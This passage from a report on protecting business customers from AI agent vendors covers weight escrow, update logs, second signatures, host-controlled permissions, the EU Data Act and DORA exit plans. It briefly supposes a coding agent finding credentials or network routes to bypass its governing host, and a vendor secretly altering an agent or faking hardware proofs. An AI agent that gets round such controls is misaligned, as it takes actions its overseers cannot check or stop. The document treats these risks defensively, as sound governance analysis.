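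A deposit also has to be complete and current. It should include the harness, instructions and filters, and somebody should load it from time to time to check that it runs. If the vendor made its last deposit in January and failed in August, the customer would get the January version of the agent.

The customer then needs hardware. Suppose a suitable server costs €20 an hour, or about €175,000 a year. The wholesaler pays €18,000 a year for its agent and could not afford the server alone. If 100 wholesalers shared a standby server, each would pay about €1,750 a year.

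Bankruptcy law can interfere with the release of an agent's weights from escrow. In the United States, a customer that licenses intellectual property from a vendor can keep its rights, including those under a related escrow agreement, if the vendor goes bankrupt and abandons the contract. A subscription to a hosted agent may not count as a licence of intellectual property, so the contract should explicitly license the customer to run the weights.

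### Public logs and second signatures

A public log of released versions gives customers more power to observe the vendor's updates. The vendor lists every version with its date and a fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the software and changes if the software is altered. Each entry is mathematically linked to the earlier ones, so outsiders who keep copies of the log can tell if the vendor changes past entries. Anthropic publishes the instructions it gives Claude in its apps, which is a simpler form of disclosure that covers only one layer of the system.

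A log lists what the vendor released, which may differ from what its servers are running. Apple narrowed this gap for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for its phones. It logs the software publicly, and an iPhone sends a request only to a server whose hardware proves it is running a listed version. Users still have to trust Apple's hardware. Apple designs both the phones and the servers, so a vendor that rents machines from several cloud companies would find this system harder to build.

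Another option is to require a second party's signature on each update, which gives an outsider some control over changes to the agent. The wholesaler's warehouse robot, for example, could be set to install only updates signed by both the vendor and an auditor. Microsoft is the second signer for programs that run deep inside Windows. It had signed the core of CrowdStrike's Falcon, but CrowdStrike did not need Microsoft's signature to release the faulty detection file of July 2024. For an agent, the requirement would have to cover the instructions and filters as well as the weights.

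A second signature protects a robot on the customer's premises better than it protects a hosted agent, because a vendor can remove the signature check from its own servers. Ansari points out that the company running a model can subvert the hardware's proof or lie about which model it is running. The auditor also costs money and delays updates, though the contract could let the vendor install an urgent fix alone and give the auditor two weeks to sign it or demand changes.

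### Permissions and records outside the vendor's system

The last arrangement leaves the agent with the vendor but keeps the customer's rules and records where the vendor cannot change them. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) sets out a design for this, the Host Governance Contract, which is an agreement between a system's runtime and its host. The runtime plans the work and can come from any vendor. The host holds the credentials, decides which actions may go ahead and keeps the authoritative record of them.

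This separation is useful because vendors mean different things by "approved". Majid compared the public documentation of three agent tools and four business platforms. In DeepSeek's harness, an approval can cover a single tool call, while in OpenAI's Codex it can cover a category of commands for a whole session. Amazon's AgentCore applies a policy automatically, which is not the same as a person's consent. One of its modes records decisions without blocking anything. A customer that carries its approvals from one product to another could give the new agent wider permission than intended.

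Under the design, a payment by the invoice agent would go through these steps:

1. The agent proposes to pay a supplier €7,200 for invoice 318. The host gives the proposal a key that identifies the run, the action and the revision.
2. The host checks whether the person the agent works for has authority to make this payment, and whether somebody else must approve it.
3. A clerk approves this exact supplier, account and amount. If the agent then changes the account number, the host treats the payment as a new revision that needs a new decision.
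4. The host records a right to send the payment once. Just before sending, it repeats its checks and permanently marks the right as used.
5. If the bank's reply gets lost, the host records the outcome as unknown, not as failed. It blocks any action that might repeat the payment until somebody finds evidence of what happened.

This would have stopped the fraud in which an overnight update led the agent to treat an account number from an email as already known. The host would have checked the number against the wholesaler's own list and asked the accounts department about it.

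Suppose the wholesaler changes vendors while the payment for invoice 318 is still unresolved. The host first stops the old agent from sending anything more. The new agent finds the invoice unpaid and proposes to pay it under a new number. The bank rejects only payment numbers it has already seen, so it would pay the invoice twice. The host holds the second payment back until a clerk finds the first one on the bank statement. Majid gives a similar example with a purchase order whose confirmation never arrives.

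When the customer switches vendors, its permissions, approvals (with their limits and expiry dates), used sending rights, unresolved actions and history carry over. The old agent's skill and habits do not. The host must authorise each new recipient of confidential documents, so the new vendor does not get access to them automatically.

Under this arrangement, the customer decides which agents may act on its systems and gains much of the power to observe and stop them. The vendor can still change the weights, harness and filters, and the customer cannot restore earlier versions.

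Majid has not built or measured the system. The paper sketches an argument that it is safe, assuming that every action the system governs passes through the host, nobody can secretly alter or roll back the host's records, and the records survive a crash. It proposes 13 tests. In one, the testers crash the host just before and just after it sends a request. In another, they lose a result, replace the agent and have the new one propose the same work under a new key. Majid recommends running the tests with at least two independently built hosts and two independently built runtimes, because testing adapters made from the same code would show little about whether different companies' products work together.

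The assumption that every action passes through the host will be hard to meet. A coding agent with broad access to a computer may find a password or network connection that lets it bypass the host. This is easier to prevent with an invoice agent, which needs access only to a mailbox, some records and a bank.

Caution also interrupts work, because by default an unknown outcome blocks every governed action in the same run. If one bank reply in 1,000 gets lost, a run of 60 payments has about a 6% chance of stopping this way (1 − 0.999⁶⁰). With one run each working day, that happens roughly once every 17 working days. The wholesaler could limit the block to payments for the same invoice if the host can reliably identify them.

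Even a perfect host cannot recall a payment it has sent, control what a vendor does with data the vendor was allowed to see, or stop a clerk from approving a bad payment. Its rules also don't prevent an agent from giving worse advice within its permissions. The wholesaler would also need a supplier for the host. Microsoft and Amazon already sell many of the necessary controls, but a customer that leases its host from either company gives that company the power to update it.

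### The right to leave under the Data Act

A host makes changing vendors safer, and the EU's Data Act is meant to make it easier. Since 12 September 2025, the act has applied to "data processing services", which are roughly cloud services. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* notes that the act covers providers outside the EU that serve customers inside it, so it can bind American vendors.

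Under the act, as published on EUR-Lex, a provider may require at most two months' notice from a customer moving to a competitor or to its own machines. The move must then finish within 30 days, or within seven months if the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can extend this period once. The service must continue throughout the move, and afterward the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data before the provider erases it. The wholesaler should copy its logs before that retrieval period ends.

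The notice period and transfer can together take three months. Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before it retires a model, so a customer should prepare to leave before that notice arrives.

From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. Until then, they may charge no more than the switch costs them. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, reports that customers may still have to pay service fees, data charges for using two providers in parallel, and their own migration costs. If the wholesaler's vendor had charged €300 to export the wholesaler's records, the ban would save the wholesaler that €300, but it would still have to pay €12,000 for new instructions and tests.

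The act does not give customers the weights, because it does not require providers to hand over trade secrets or anything protected by intellectual property rights. Providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, have to help the customer achieve equivalent results at the new provider. Software providers only have to offer open interfaces and, where no common standard applies, export the customer's data in a commonly used, machine-readable format. The wholesaler could probably take its invoices and instructions to a competitor, but it would have to get the new agent to behave like the old one without the old provider's help.

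Lawyers and regulators also disagree about which software services the act covers. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) expects most providers of software as a service to have to comply. Schjødt's *Data Act impact on SaaS business models and contracts* cites European Commission guidance that includes such services if they have the features in the legal definition. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) describes narrower draft guidance from ACM, the Dutch competition and consumer authority, under which the act covers a service only if the customer uses it precisely for its access to shared computing capacity. A model that a developer rents through an API might meet that test, but the wholesaler's agent might fall outside the act because the wholesaler uses it to get invoices paid.

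The rules may also change soon. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on a wider package of amendments to EU digital law, which they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* analyses an earlier Council draft that would have expressly allowed proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and exempted smaller software providers from most switching duties under contracts made by 12 September 2025. Such penalties could undo much of the benefit of free switching. If the wholesaler had signed for three years at €1,500 a month and owed 20% of the remaining fees, leaving after one year would cost it €7,200.

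Perhaps few customers will use the right, even where it clearly applies. Analist.nl's *ACM*, a regulator's announcement from October 2026, reports that Dutch energy suppliers want to depend less on dominant cloud companies but seldom switch because they fear high costs and disruption. It also reports that those that switched were satisfied. The others may overestimate the difficulty, or the companies that switched may have been those that could do so most easily.

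Customers that want more than the act provides can start from the European Commission's non-binding standard clauses for cloud contracts. According to Maples Group's *The EU Data Act's Switching Framework*, these clauses include modules on exit, business continuity and non-amendment. Using them saves a small customer the cost of drafting its own terms, but the vendor can refuse them.

### Exit plans for banks

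The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers and most other financial companies to have a documented exit plan for any outside technology service they use for a critical or important function. They must test and review the plan. It must allow for the vendor's failure and for a decline in quality, identify alternatives, and set out how the company would move the work and data to another provider or back in-house. The contract must include a transition period in which the vendor keeps the service running.

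Suppose a bank leases an agent to check mortgage applications. A good plan for switching vendors would include, besides the name of a second vendor, the bank's own copies of its instructions and past cases, the second agent's pass rate on those cases, and the number of employees needed to check applications by hand during the switch. The bank pays for this preparation even if it never leaves, but being able to leave within a month strengthens its position when it negotiates the next contract.

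DORA puts these duties on the bank, which must then get the vendor to agree to the necessary terms. Large banks can usually do this. A vendor that changes its standard contract to win their business may end up offering some of the same terms to wholesalers.

EU supervisors also oversee technology providers that they designate as critical to the financial system. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 providers. It includes the cloud companies of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The supervisors can inspect these providers and make recommendations. If a provider ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or stop using the service. A bank that followed such an order would need its exit plan immediately, even if it was satisfied with the vendor.

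### Five events

The table compares how the arrangements would work in five situations. In one, a government issues an order like the US order of June 2026, which cut off foreign customers. In another, a dishonest vendor secretly alters the agent for its own benefit.

| Arrangement | Faulty update | Urgent security fix | Vendor bankruptcy | Government order | Dishonest vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
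| Long pinning | Helps in the pinned layers | Harms if the fix needs new weights | No help | No help | Little help; the vendor can break the pin unseen |
| Customer approval | Helps if tests find the fault | Harms by causing delay | No help | No help | Helps only if the vendor cannot skip it |
| Customer's own cloud | Helps while the old version stays available | Harms if the operator is slow to install it | Helps only if the customer may keep and run its copy | A disconnected copy keeps running; a cloud account may not | Blocks later changes, but not flaws already in the weights |
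| Escrow | Little help | No help; the deposit may lack the fix | Helps if the customer can run the deposit | Fails if the order covers the deposit | Little help, except as evidence |
| Public log | Helps to find the cause | Little effect | No help | No help | Helps if customers can check what is running |
| Second signature | Helps if the signer tests well | Harms unless there is an exception | No help | Could block a forced change, but not a shutdown | Helps if the vendor cannot remove the check |
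| Outside permissions and records | Limits the damage | Helps; the customer can restrict the agent until the fix arrives | Saves the records, not the agent | Saves the records, not the agent | Limits actions, but not bad advice |

None of the seven arrangements handles all five events. Customer approval is among the best protections against a faulty update but among the worst arrangements for an urgent fix. Escrow is designed for bankruptcy and helps little with the other events. Keeping permissions and records outside the vendor's system helps somewhat with all five, but it never keeps the agent itself running.

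A customer can combine arrangements, though some combinations leave the same gap. Pinning, approval and a second signature all slow down bad updates, but a company with all three would still lose its agent if its vendor went bankrupt. It would do better to add a replacement that the vendor does not control, which could be an open-weight model for simple work. To withstand a US order, the company hosting the replacement would also have to be outside US jurisdiction.

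The wholesaler could start with inexpensive measures: keeping its own list of supplier accounts, enforcing payment limits at the bank, copying the agent's logs every night, and processing one day's invoices each quarter on the replacement. It could test ordinary updates before accepting them, where the vendor allows that, and install urgent fixes immediately. It would still be exposed to a vendor that slightly favoured certain suppliers without breaking any of the wholesaler's rules.
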